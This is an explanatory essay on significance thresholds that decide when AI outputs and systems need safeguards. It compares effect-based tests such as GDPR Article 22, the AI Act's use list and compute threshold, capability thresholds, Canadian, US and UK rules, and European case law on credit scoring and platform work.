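# Significance thresholds for AI: deciding which outputs and systems need safeguards

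## What a significance threshold does

A significance threshold is a test for whether an AI output, system or model matters enough to need safeguards. Safeguards here are duties that begin once something meets the threshold. For example, a person may have to review the output, the organisation may have to explain it, or the developer may have to test the model, register it or guard it more securely. Laws and AI companies' safety policies both contain such thresholds.

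Most AI systems never pass a significance threshold. A spam filter sorts millions of messages a day, and nobody proposes that a person check each one. The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties short of a ban for high-risk systems, a category that the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes as "limited and proportionate". The Commission says it kept the category small to avoid putting a regulatory burden on most systems, even in sensitive fields such as employment and education.

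### When a safeguard is worth its cost

The reasoning behind this fits on one line. A safeguard is worth applying when

$$p \times H \times s > c$$

where $p$ is the probability that the output causes harm, $H$ is the size of the harm, $s$ is the share of it that the safeguard prevents, and $c$ is the cost of applying the safeguard once.

In an invented example, 2% of a lender's refusals are wrongful and each wrongful refusal costs the applicant 5,000 euros, so the expected harm is 0.02 × 5,000 = 100 euros per refusal. Review by a competent person halves that harm, a benefit of 50 euros for a cost of 20, so somebody should do it. Suppose a clothes shop's size recommendations get the same review, 10% of them are wrong, and each mistake costs the customer 15 euros of trouble. If the review again prevents half the harm, it still costs 20 euros per recommendation but brings only 75 cents of benefit.

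Reviewers must catch at least one error in five for the review to justify its cost to the lender. If they have forty files to sign in a morning and catch only one error in ten, the benefit drops to 10 euros, which is less than the review costs. The applicant bears the harm while the lender pays for the review, so a lender that considers only its own finances will skip a review that is well worth doing. This is the usual argument for making review a legal duty.

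So far the lender has reviewed either every refusal or none. Suppose the 2% average comes from two groups of equal size, one in which 4% of refusals are wrongful and one in which none are. Reviewing every refusal yields a net 30 euros per refusal. Reviewing only the risky group yields 80 euros for each refusal in that group and nothing for the rest, or 40 on average. Telling the groups apart is therefore worth 10 euros per refusal. A threshold that separates them has to be roughly right, but it also has to cost less than that to apply, so a test that costs 11 euros per refusal is not worth running, however accurate it is.

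### Stand-ins for harm

Some industries can set numerical limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues consider such limits, stated as a likelihood and a severity, the most principled thresholds available. But they judged estimates of risk from the most capable AI systems too unreliable to base a decision on. They advised companies to use such limits to help choose capability thresholds (levels of ability at which stronger safeguards begin), and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

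The lender has the same problem on a smaller scale. It can easily look up the cost of a review, but the other quantities are harder to estimate. It can't count its wrongful refusals, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The harm from a wrongful refusal also varies widely. One applicant loses an afternoon going to another bank, while another can't repair the car she needs to get to work. How much of this harm a review prevents depends on how tired the reviewer is.

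Each of the four approaches therefore uses a proxy for expected harm that is easier to observe. An effect-based test, such as Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, uses the seriousness of a decision for the person it concerns. A use list, such as Annex III of the AI Act, uses the system's purpose. A training-compute threshold, such as the AI Act's line at 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetical steps of training), is less direct. It relies on two relationships, since more computation tends to produce a more capable model and a more capable model can do more damage. A capability threshold, which AI companies usually use in their own safety policies, relies only on the second because the developer tests the model's abilities directly.

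| Approach | What is measured | When | By whom | Safeguards that follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect-based test | How seriously a decision affects the person | When someone makes the decision, or after a complaint | The deciding organisation, then a regulator or court | Human review, a chance to contest, an explanation |
| Use list | The purpose the provider intends for the system | Before the system goes on the market | The provider, under a supervising authority | Risk management, accuracy requirements, human oversight |
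| Training compute | Operations used to train the model | Estimated before training, checked after it | The developer; outsiders can verify the figure | Model testing, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| Capability threshold | What the model can do in tests | During development and before release | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | Stronger security, limits on release or use |

No row in the table contains a probability of harm. Koessler and colleagues remark that the AI Act's risk categories, despite their name, are not defined by likelihood and severity. Other criteria can entirely replace an assessment of harm. For example, the Act exempts listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, and on the European Commission's reading, a provider that meets one of the exemption's conditions faces no separate inquiry into whether the system is dangerous.

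A limit on expected harm relies on the principle of utility, as Koessler and colleagues say of risk thresholds, and gives less weight to process and individual liberties. Someone refused a loan may be owed a reason even if the explanation prevents no loss. People who think so will want a threshold based on what happened to the person, even when explanations fail a cost-benefit test.

### Fixed lines and judgements on the facts

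The table also includes a choice lawmakers have long faced, between rules and standards. A rule's content is set before anyone acts, while much of a standard's content is decided afterwards, when a judge or official looks at the facts. "Speed Limit 55" is a rule and "drive safely" is a standard. These examples come from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, and Winter and Bullock (2024) apply them to the regulation of new technology in *The Governance Misspecification Problem*.

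*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. Rules typically cost more to create because someone has to work out the answers in advance. Standards cost more to use because people must guess how an adjudicator will see their conduct, and the adjudicator must then decide. When people can find out cheaply what a rule requires, their conduct is also more likely to reflect that rule than a standard whose content is decided only after they act.

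Drafting is a one-time cost, but applying a rule or standard costs money in every case, so rules become more economical as similar cases multiply. Suppose a rule costs 1 million euros to write and 1 euro to apply per case, while a standard costs 100,000 euros to write and 10 euros to apply. The rule becomes cheaper overall after 100,000 cases.

The GDPR governs automated decisions with a standard, although lenders, employers and insurers make them in vast numbers, while the very few developers who train models near 10^25 FLOP face a numerical threshold. Judged only by the number of cases, this looks nearly backwards, but both choices can be defended. Automated decisions vary so much that a single rule for mortgages, job applications and parking fines would be hard to write. A developer about to spend millions on a training run needs to know beforehand whether duties will follow. Pistillo,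 Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, find compute attractive partly because a developer can estimate it before training and others can verify it afterwards.

Kaplow separated all this from the question of simplicity. A rule can be intricate, as the use list shows. Annex III covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, and the European Commission needs several pages to explain that one entry. Its draft guidelines include mortgages and credit for ordinary consumers but exclude premium credit cards and loans for leisure travel. Not all of the list's content is set in advance, either, since the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

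### Catching too much and too little

Any stand-in will give the wrong result in some cases. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers conduct that its purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive when it misses conduct that its purpose gives reason to cover. Winter and Bullock illustrate both with a rule much discussed in legal philosophy, "no vehicles in the park". If the purpose is to spare visitors diesel fumes, the rule is over-inclusive because it also bans vehicles that emit none. If the purpose is to stop loud music, it is under-inclusive because it doesn't cover most loudspeakers, which are not attached to vehicles.

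For AI, the equivalent errors are requiring safeguards for systems that do not need them and failing to require them for systems that do. For example, a law that required human review of every refused loan above 10,000 euros would cover a prosperous applicant with three other offers, but not an applicant who lost her job because she was refused 600 euros for a car repair.

A rule can make these errors and still be a good one. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, but it may still be worth having because drivers can follow it and the police can enforce it. A drafter has to weigh the cost of each kind of error. In the earlier example, a needless review wastes 20 euros and a missed refusal from the risky group loses 80. One miss costs as much as four needless reviews, so a sensible drafter would cover too many cases rather than too few.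 Covering too many is a more serious error when the safeguard is expensive. A duty to run a battery of safety tests could ruin a university laboratory, and Pistillo and colleagues favour compute thresholds partly because cutting-edge training is too expensive for small companies and academics, who therefore stay below the threshold.

### One refusal under four tests

A woman asks a lender for 8,000 euros to replace a broken boiler. The lender buys her credit score from an outside firm, which calculates it with its own AI system. A general-purpose model, meaning one made for many different tasks, summarizes her bank statements, payslips and letters on one page. A clerk reads the page, looks at the score and signs the refusal.

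An effect-based test starts with the loan refusal, which is the kind of outcome it is meant to cover. The clerk's role complicates the case because Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and he signed the refusal. If he read the file and was free to lend, he made the decision. If he always follows the score, there is a good argument that the score was the decision and that the outside firm made it. The summary matters only through its effect on him.

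A list of high-risk uses clearly covers credit scoring. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that a credit agency runs to produce scores that third parties use to grant or refuse loans. The system is still high-risk if a clerk signs off on the loan decision, because human involvement "has no effect on the classification".

The summary is harder to classify. The closest example in the draft comes from public benefits, where a tool that summarises medical reports is exempt from the high-risk category if it only summarises and the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports. By analogy, the lender's summariser is exempt if the clerk has to open the file. It is not exempt if the summary includes an assessment of the applicant's reliability, because that is profiling (automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person), which rules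 out the exemption. It is also not exempt if the lender builds the score and summary into one tool whose joint output materially influences the decision. Even for a high-risk system, the duties do not apply yet, because the rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable.

A training-compute threshold reverses the order of concern. Suppose the outside firm fitted its scoring system to a million past borrowers, with a hundred facts about each and a thousand operations per fact. That makes 10^11 operations, a hundred trillion times fewer than the threshold of 10^25. The general-purpose model may well exceed the threshold. If it does, its developer must assess and reduce large-scale risks, test the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Those duties are the same whether the model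 summarises loan files or writes poems, and none of them entitles the applicant to an explanation or a review of the decision.

A capability threshold sorts the parts in much the same way, though it does not apply to the clerk. A credit-scoring system cannot help anyone attack a power grid. The general-purpose model might be able to, and if tests show that it can, its developer's policy may require tighter security or limits on who can use it.

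The answers differ partly because each test applies to something different (a decision, a purpose, an amount of computation, an ability) and partly because the tests guard against different harms. The first two are meant to protect the person refused the loan. The other two are mainly meant to protect people who may never deal with the lender, such as the victims of a cyberattack. The AI Act contains both kinds of test because, as the European Parliament puts it, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A single component can therefore be subject to heavy duties under one part of the Act and none under another.

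The thresholds can also all miss the part of the system that caused the harm. Suppose the score was accurate, but the summary left out a hospital letter explaining three missed payments, and the clerk, who was supposed to read the file, read only the summary. The developer has tested the model for dangerous abilities and secured it. The summariser is exempt from the high-risk duties because the clerk must check its work. The lender can point to the clerk's signature as proof that a person made the decision.

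## The case for judging the effect on the person

People who favour an effect-based test argue that the law should require safeguards when a decision affects someone seriously enough, whatever produced it. Suppose a lender refuses a woman an 8,000-euro loan to replace her boiler, leaving her without heating. The effect on her is the same whether the refusal came from a clerk, a points table on a 1980s mainframe or a language model, and however much computation it took.

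The argument for judging effects is practical as well as moral. Drafters who list technologies or sectors have to guess which ones will matter, and people go unprotected wherever the guess is wrong. Writing the rule in terms of effects avoids most of this guesswork. Several EU governments made a similar argument in 2026, when the European Commission wanted to add an article about AI to the GDPR. They objected that the GDPR is technology-neutral and applies "regardless of the underlying technology", according to *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the Council of the EU's explanatory note on a draft compromise.

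The person affected also knows things that the organisations building and using the system cannot. A lender reviewing a woman's application for 8,000 euros may not know that she has a newborn at home. The firm that built the scoring system doesn't see her application or know about the baby, and no laboratory test of the model would reveal that information. If she has a right to object, she can tell someone with the power to act on it.

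### From personality profiles to significant effects

*Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022), a study of more than 70 European cases, traces the wording of Article 22 to the French data protection law of 1978. Under that law, no court could base a decision that involved judging someone's behaviour on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality, and no public authority or private company could base one on such processing alone. The law also gave people the right to know and challenge the information and reasoning that a computer had used against them.

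The French rule's coverage did not depend on how much a decision mattered. It covered even a trivial judgement of someone's character if a machine had made it, but did not cover a ruinous decision that involved no such judgement.

The EU introduced a test of importance in 1995. Article 15 of its Data Protection Directive required member states to give everyone a right not to be subject to automated decisions that had legal effects for them or "significantly" affected them. The directive also kept a version of the French condition, so the right applied only if the processing evaluated something about the person, such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. Few cases ever tested these conditions. In one, in 1998, France's highest court held that a statistical comparison of a physiotherapist's billing with that of colleagues fell outside the rule because it did not define anyone's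 personality.

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, dropped the second condition. Article 22 mentions profiling but does not require it, so a system that stops the benefits of everyone whose form arrives late can qualify even though it does not evaluate anyone. The drafters also added explicit consent as a ground for automating a decision, and they raised the threshold for effects by putting the word "similarly" before "significantly affects". Europe's data protection authorities interpret this to mean that the effect must now be comparable to a change in someone's legal position.

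### How Article 22 works

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna explain that this right applies only when three conditions are all met.

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, meaning that someone or something settled a matter about a particular person, formally enough to be distinct from the steps that prepared it. The decision must also rest solely on automated processing. An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee rubber-stamp the machine's output, because the employee needs the authority and competence to change the result. But if a person reviews the case and takes other factors into account, the article does not apply. Finally, the effect must be legal or similarly significant. Losing a benefit that the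 law grants and having a contract cancelled are both legal effects.

The word "solely" in Article 22 is awkward for people who judge a decision by its effect on the person. An applicant's house is just as cold if a clerk read the file for four minutes. The usual reply is that the main safeguard Article 22 would provide is a human decision-maker, so requiring one would add nothing when a human already decides. That reply works when the clerk really decides. But when the clerk relies heavily on a score without quite rubber-stamping it, the applicant can suffer the full effect and have no claim under Article 22.

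Even a decision that meets all three conditions may be lawful. Article 22(2) lets an organisation automate it in any of these cases:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) of the GDPR requires it to protect the person's rights. The person must at least be able to have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Where the organisation relies on a law, that law must provide the protection. Article 22(4) adds stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Article 22(3) does not include an explanation in its minimum protections, but other GDPR articles entitle people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions.

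Lawyers still argue about whether Article 22 is a right that people have to invoke or a prohibition that applies from the start. Member states had split on the same question under the 1995 directive, with Belgium writing a prohibition and Sweden letting people opt out. If a lender automatically refuses 50,000 applications a year and 500 applicants object, it needs a valid exception for only those 500 decisions if Article 22 is a right to invoke, but for all 50,000 if it is a prohibition. The data protection authorities hold that it is a prohibition, whether or not the person takes any action.

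### What the authorities count as significant

The fullest official account of "similarly significant" is in WP251, guidelines that the EU's national data protection authorities jointly adopted in 2017 and revised in February 2018. WP251 requires an effect to be great or important enough to deserve attention. Under its criteria, the decision should have the potential to significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or, at the extreme, lead to exclusion or discrimination.

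The first criterion doesn't help much, since it uses "significantly" to explain "significant". Duration and exclusion are more useful, because an organisation can at least ask how long a refusal will last and what it shuts the person out of. The examples help most. The authorities named decisions that affect someone's finances (such as eligibility for credit), access to health services or education, or job opportunities. The GDPR's preamble mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment with no human involvement.

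The authorities found targeted advertising harder to classify. They thought that most of it falls below the threshold, such as an advertisement for a mainstream fashion shop shown to women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region. They listed features that could put an advertisement above the threshold: how intrusively the advertiser tracked the person across websites and devices, what the person expected and wanted, how the advertisement was delivered, and whether the advertiser exploited a known vulnerability. For example, someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing offers of high-interest loans may take one and fall further into debt. A personalised price can also cross the threshold if it is so high that it effectively bars someone from buying.

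The loan example shows a problem with judging decisions one at a time. If each advertisement has a one in 200 chance of leading this person to take out a bad loan, a single advertisement hardly matters, but after 200 of them the chance that he has taken out at least one such loan is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. The authorities describe him as targeted "regularly", so they seem to have had the whole series in mind, although Article 22 refers to "a decision". Their example also makes significance depend on who receives the advertisement, since the same offer is harmless to someone with savings.

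### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, rates systems by their effect on a numerical scale. It binds federal departments but not private companies. It covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it, so a department can't avoid the directive by having an official sign off on the system's decisions.

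Before a department launches a system, its staff complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire of about a hundred questions. It covers topics including how long the effects of the decision will last, how easily the department can reverse them, whose interests are at stake, what data the system uses and how the algorithm works. Points from one set of answers make up a raw risk score, and points from another make up a mitigation score for precautions such as consultation and testing for bias. If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum, the department takes 15% off the raw score. The result, as a share of the highest possible score, determines the system's level.

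| Level | Share of maximum score | Likely effects | Who makes the decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A person must make the final decision | The department's deputy head |
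| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person must make the final decision | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Other duties also increase with the level. At Level I the department can explain common results on a web page, while at higher levels a person it refuses can get an explanation of their case. Review by outside experts starts at Level II.

A system that scores 110 points out of a hypothetical maximum of 200 is at 55%, which puts it in Level III, where a person must make every final decision. If the department then improves its precautions until the mitigation score passes 80%, the system's score drops to 93.5 points, or just under 47%, and it moves to Level II, where it may decide alone. The effect on a refused applicant may be exactly the same as before. The trade is reasonable if the precautions really reduce mistakes, but the score reflects the system's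 design and the department's diligence, not just the seriousness of the decision.

### The American and British versions

The White House's Office of Management and Budget set the current test for US federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. AI is "high-impact" when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on interests including civil rights, privacy, health, safety, and access to education, housing, credit and employment. Agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer affected people a way to appeal.

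The American definition differs from Article 22 in two ways. It replaces "solely" with "a principal basis", so it covers decisions in which a clerk relies on a score, and AI can be high-impact even with human oversight. It also protects critical infrastructure and strategic assets such as classified information, so an AI system can be high-impact even if no identifiable individual stands to lose anything. OMB added a list of uses presumed to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis. An agency official can rebut the presumption for a particular use, so the list is a starting point for judging effects.

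The United Kingdom kept the European threshold but changed the rules for decisions that meet it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which centre on "significant decisions", meaning those with a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which is close to the EU's position.

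For ordinary personal data, the UK Parliament removed the general rule that significant automated decisions must be based on contract, legal authority or consent. A British lender can now automate its refusals on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, provided that it tells applicants about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restriction survives, in modified form, for sensitive data. The EU and Britain define significance in almost the same way, but if a decision is significant, EU law may prohibit the organisation from automating it at all, while British law usually only requires safeguards for the person affected.

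The Act also lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on whether particular kinds of decision count as significant and whether particular kinds of human involvement count as meaningful.

### Whether anyone can know in advance

The main complaint about judging the effect on the person is that nobody can know beforehand which effects will count as significant. A company has to decide whether to build in human review when it designs a system, perhaps years before a judge looks at any of the decisions. WP251 concedes that it is difficult to be precise about the threshold. Under its approach to advertising, whether an ad has a significant effect depends on the recipient's vulnerabilities, which the advertiser may not know.

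History lends the complaint some weight. In Kaplow's account a standard acquires much of its content when adjudicators apply it, and for a long time hardly anyone applied this one. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna found that the 1995 rule was scarcely enforced. Up to April 2022 they collected 19 court rulings and more than 50 decisions, opinions and pieces of guidance from regulators, covering the whole GDPR and not only Article 22. The EU's Court of Justice had not yet interpreted Article 22 at all, 27 years after the directive introduced the test. (It did so for the first time in 2023, in the *SCHUFA* case on credit scores.)

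Defenders reply that guidance and graded levels supply the missing certainty. Guidance does this for the decisions that people worry about most. No competent lawyer would tell a bank that an automated loan refusal is probably insignificant, or tell a university that about an automated rejection. The doubtful cases are mostly in areas like advertising, personalised prices and small changes to an account. Failing to treat one of those as significant is also less serious than it looks, at least in the EU. Even if Article 22 does not cover the decision, other GDPR rules require the organisation to have a lawful ground for using the data and to treat people fairly.

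How much the remaining doubt matters depends on enforcement. A hypothetical company would spend 20,000 euros a year on safeguards and lose 200,000 if it were found to have broken the law. If it were certain to face a challenge, it would adopt the safeguards whenever it saw more than a 10% chance that a court would call the decision significant, and so would protect many people who didn't need it. If only one violation in 50 ever reached a regulator, even a certain violation would have an expected cost of only 4,000 euros, and the company would skip the safeguards however clear the law was. Sharper wording would therefore help the company in the first case but wouldn't change its behaviour in the second.

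Canada's levels give a department an answer before launch. They also limit the effect of a small mistake, since a system wrongly placed in Level I instead of Level II escapes only some duties. A mistake between Levels II and III matters much more, because at Level III a person has to take over the decision. The drawback of this certainty is that the questionnaire sets one level for a whole system based on its expected effects. An applicant for whom an ordinary Level II refusal would be catastrophic therefore stays in Level II, even though an effect-based test is meant to protect people in her position.

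The same thing happens with guidance. Each example that the authorities add makes the standard more predictable and more like a list. If a British minister used the power to declare decisions significant by regulation, the standard would become a list for those decisions. So the reply to the complaint succeeds, but mostly by borrowing from the rival approach. The general wording also covers serious cases that nobody thought to list. Supporters of the effect-based test have to accept uncertainty in advance about those cases, which seems reasonable when the listed examples already settle most decisions.

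### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. Its new version of Article 22 appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), an early document from the member states' negotiations. The article would still cover decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. But it would replace the right not to be subject to such a decision with a rule that an organisation may base one solely on automated processing only under one of the three existing exceptions.

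That wording might have helped settle the old argument on the side of a prohibition, since "only where" would apply whether or not anyone objected. The contentious part was the contract exception, which would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". Under WP251, an organisation that relies on this exception has to consider whether a less intrusive method would work, and if an effective one exists, automation is not "necessary". A lender with enough clerks to read its files would struggle to pass that test, but under the Commission's text, having those clerks would no longer count against it.

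The member states in the Council of the EU first removed the proposal to weaken Article 22 of the GDPR. In March 2026, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a commentary from a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a compromise in which the proposal was "no longer present". According to the Council's April note, a new compromise reinstated an amendment to Article 22 but preserved the right not to be subject to automated decisions and left the GDPR's three exceptions unchanged. The Commission's point about contracts moved to recital 38, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but cannot override the articles.

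The move was smaller than it sounds. Recital 38 in the June draft of the negotiating mandate, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), states that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken the decision. It adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated solutions should choose the least intrusive. This compares only automated systems and leaves out the clerks, as the Commission's version did. A court could still read "necessary" more strictly, and would have more freedom to do so than if the Commission's words were in the article itself.

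Ambassadors from the member states examined a later compromise on 7 October 2026 without adopting it, and agreed the Council's mandate on 21 October. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the changes made in between concerned trade secrets and the burden on small companies. Talks on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament adopts its own position. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the file, according to the Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, and members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. In late October, Rijo found no date for a vote. EU leaders had asked in March for agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026, but this one now looks unlikely to meet that deadline. As of December 2026, Article 22 still applies in its original wording.

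## What courts and regulators have counted as a significant effect

Article 22 of the GDPR sets no sum of money or length of time at which an effect on someone becomes significant. Courts and data protection authorities have had to decide this through individual complaints, most of them about credit or work arranged through an app. When people lose, it is more often because they can't show that an automated system caused the harm, and rarely because the harm was too small.

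### A credit score as a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to pay what they owe. It bases each score on the past behavior of a group of people with similar characteristics. After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman called OQ in the court papers, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the lending decisions.

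The data protection authority in Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, so she took the authority to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether SCHUFA's scoring could itself be a "decision" under Article 22. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers call the *SCHUFA* judgment, the CJEU ruled that it could. The judgment discusses the three conditions of Article 22 in turn.

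The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble says a decision "may include a measure", and the court found the word broad enough to cover the calculation of a credit score. The next condition, that the decision be based solely on automated processing, was easily met because everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. When the score itself is the decision, this condition is met even if a bank employee handles the application afterwards.

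The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. The CJEU concluded that such a score affects the applicant at least significantly. An agency's automated score is therefore an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to agree, carry out or end a contract. The phrase "draws strongly" is part of the condition about effects. In the German text, the contract must depend "maßgeblich" (roughly "decisively") on the score, and German courts have argued about that requirement ever since.

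The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA's scoring would be mere preparation, Article 22 would not apply to it, and OQ could not make SCHUFA explain its logic. The bank would have to answer her, but a bank generally doesn't know how the agency arrived at the score.

This partly solves the problem of a clerk who relies heavily on a score but doesn't accept it automatically. The clerk's involvement may take the lender's refusal outside Article 22, but the score itself can still count as a decision by the agency. The court also agreed with the data protection authorities that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which had long been disputed.

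The court did not discuss how badly OQ needed the loan. It took for granted that a refused loan matters and inferred the significance of the score from the lender's reliance on it. Whether the agency has made a decision can therefore depend on how the lender uses the score. Suppose SCHUFA sends one applicant's poor score to two lenders. The first refuses 95% of people with poor scores and 5% of people with good scores. The second also looks at payslips and savings, and refuses 30% of people with poor scores and 25% of people with good scores. SCHUFA has probably made a decision in the first case and not in the second, although it did the same thing both times and may not know how either lender uses its scores.

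### What a refused customer can find out

The next case concerned a phone contract worth 10 euros a month. A mobile operator in Austria turned a customer down because of an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet, although the customer's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer meaningful information about the logic involved, or had at least not properly explained why it couldn't. The court that had to enforce this ruling was unsure what the company must do in practice and asked the CJEU, according to a summary on the website of Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

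The CJEU replied on 27 February 2025, and Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), restated the answer in a later decision. The person is entitled to an explanation that she can understand of how the mechanism works and why it produced this result. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every processing step isn't enough. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome. An agency might say that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. She needs this information to contest the decision.

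An agency can't refuse just by citing trade secrecy. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, a survey of European cases, explains that a court or supervisory authority has to weigh the secret against the person's right. Mike also describes a similar earlier decision, in which the Swedish authority fined the bank Klarna in 2022. Klarna's privacy notice listed the types of data it used but did not tell customers which circumstances would always lead to a refusal.

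Over two years, the Austrian phone contract would have cost 240 euros. The CJEU did not rule on whether being refused it was a significant effect, because the Austrian court had already ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation. The case still suggests that a low price does not by itself put a refusal below the threshold. That makes sense because the harm of being without a phone has little to do with the monthly fee.

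### Drivers, couriers and a hidden account

Ride-hailing apps make many kinds of decision about each driver, from which rides they get to whether they keep their account. Uber and Ola drivers challenged several of these in Amsterdam. In 2021 the District Court set a fairly high bar, requiring effects to be "impactful, long-term or lasting" to count as significant. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned much of what the District Court had decided.

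The appeal court readily accepted that deactivation had a significant effect on drivers. Mike recounts that Uber's fraud detection had led to four drivers losing their accounts and their livelihoods. Uber argued that staff in Kraków had reviewed the cases, but it could not show what those staff had done, and the drivers had no real chance to be heard. The court treated the terminations as solely automated and ordered Uber to disclose the criteria behind them.

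The District Court had held that the economic effects of not being allocated a ride were too short-term to count as significant. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that ride allocation and fare-setting software both have a significant effect because they bear directly on what a driver can earn. It reached a similar result for the fraud probability scores and earnings profiles that Ola kept on its drivers and used in distributing work, and ordered Ola to explain them.

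The District Court had already found in 2021 that Ola's automatic penalties had a significant effect. It held that deducting money for poor performance changed a driver's rights under the contract and was important enough to influence how drivers behave. But it found no significant effect when Uber temporarily suspended a driver after a fraud alert, because the suspension was reversible.

In July 2024, the same District Court found a significant effect outside paid work. X's automated systems had wrongly linked a post by Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, to child sexual exploitation. The post was about an EU proposal to combat child sexual abuse material. X then made his account harder for others to find, without telling him. The court counted this restriction as a significant effect because Mekić used the account professionally. On that reasoning, someone who used their account only for personal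 posts might have lost, even though X would have treated both accounts the same way.

In 2021, Italy's data protection authority ruled against two food delivery companies over their treatment of couriers. Deliveroo ranked its riders automatically and used the rankings to determine access to delivery slots at peak hours. A single shift mattered little, but the authority found that the pattern of shifts affected riders' earnings and prospects. Foodinho, the Italian arm of Glovo, argued that its system was not solely automated because employees had set its parameters by hand, but the authority rejected this argument. If setting the parameters were enough human involvement, almost no software would count as solely automated, since somebody always chooses the rules.

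### An energy contract refused within a minute

On 17 October 2023 a service company in Austria applied online for electricity and gas from the supplier Unsere Wasserkraft on behalf of a client. The client received an email welcoming him as a customer and then, within the same minute, another rejecting him for poor creditworthiness. Between the two emails, the supplier's system had fetched his "RiskIndicator" score from the credit agency KSV1870. He said the score was 403, and the supplier's correspondence suggested that its system automatically refused anyone at 400 or above. After he complained, KSV1870 checked the score by hand and gave him a better one.

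The supplier argued that the refusal had no significant effect because the customer had found another contract. The Datenschutzbehörde rejected that argument in September 2025 because he had spent time and money looking for a replacement and the new contract was less favourable. The authority added that cancelling a contract a minute after it was made could count as a legal effect, especially when it was for household energy, a basic need.

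This is the clearest ruling so far on whether a decision can still have a significant effect when the person has an alternative, and the authority was surely right that it can. A refused borrower can usually find a more expensive lender. If that made the refusal insignificant, Article 22 would protect borrowers only after every lender had turned them away.

Both companies had therefore made automated decisions with a significant effect, but only KSV1870 had breached Article 22. The supplier could rely on the exception for decisions necessary to enter into a contract. The supplier received between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month, and the authority calculated that at half an hour each, even 6,000 would take 3,000 hours, the work of about 18 full-time employees. The authority considered this an unreasonable burden, and thought that asking new customers to pay in advance would make the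 supplier less competitive. KSV1870 had neither a contract with the man nor his consent, and no law authorised the scoring. The authority forbade it to calculate scores about him for automated decisions unless he consented, and ordered both companies to explain what they had done.

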